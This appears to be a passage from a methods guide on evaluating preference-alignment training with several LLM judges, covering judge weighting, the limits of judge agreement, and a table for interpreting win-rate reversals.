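Weighting judges by how well they fit the learned ranking can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose three judges overrate A and give it 60% of decisive verdicts, while a fourth correctly gives B 55%. The model's best fit puts A first and gives the fourth judge a weight near zero, because its verdicts do not match the ranking the other three produced. Xu and colleagues say that this weight, γ, measures how well a judge distinguishes models along the learned ranking, not whether the judge is correct. Their model also assumes that judges' errors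 are independent given the scores and weights, and it has no term for a judge's bias toward a particular method.

A preference-alignment study should publish each judge's results first and treat any combined figure as a summary of them. If the combined result depends on how the judges are weighted, readers can see from the separate results which judges cause the difference.

### Why agreement does not establish correctness

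Several judges can agree because one method is better, because they share a bias, or because the saved answers happened to favour that method. A judge check alone cannot distinguish these explanations. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve judges read the same pairs of answers. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of those voters may have chosen badly, but a unanimous panel is still weak evidence of what a particular user will prefer.

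Agreement between judges is more informative when a judge's likely bias favors the losing method. If A beats B even under a judge from the model family that supplied B's training labels, the judge's preference for familiar answers is unlikely to explain the win. This is another reason to record every connection between judges and methods before looking at the results.

### Reading the outcome

A reversal in the final table is beyond noise if the 95% interval for the interaction excludes zero and at least one judge shows a significant lead in each direction. A significant lead from one judge and an opposite lead that isn't significant from another would not be enough.

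Huang and Galatolo's results contain examples of the first three outcomes. When the larger judge replaces the smaller one, CA-ZODPO's margin over the SFT model changes but keeps its sign. Against MeZO, CA-ZODPO's tie rate falls by 6.2 points, but its decisive win rate rises only from 58.3% to 60.0%. CA-ZODPO and ordinary DPO also swap places when ranked by their margins over the SFT model, but this reversal is within noise.

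| Outcome | Conclusion it permits | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Levels shift but signs hold | The same method leads under the tested judges, but its win rate depends on the judge | Report the range of margins and do not compare the win rate with figures from other judges |
| Ties change but the decisive win rate holds | The judges differ in how often they pick a winner, with similar preferences when they do | Report the net margin, compare tie rates between methods and have people label some of the ties |
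| A sign flips within noise | The data do not show which method is better or whether the judges truly disagree | Compare the two methods directly on more prompts, or report the order as unresolved |
| A sign flips beyond noise along family lines | The order depends on the judge family, through either bias or a real difference in what the judges recognise | Have people label prompts on which the families disagree, add another unrelated family and do not hide the split in an average |
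| A judge stops discriminating | That judge's results are no evidence that the methods are equal | Test it on pairs with a known winner, check the prompt and the program that reads verdicts, then repair or exclude it under the rule set beforehand |
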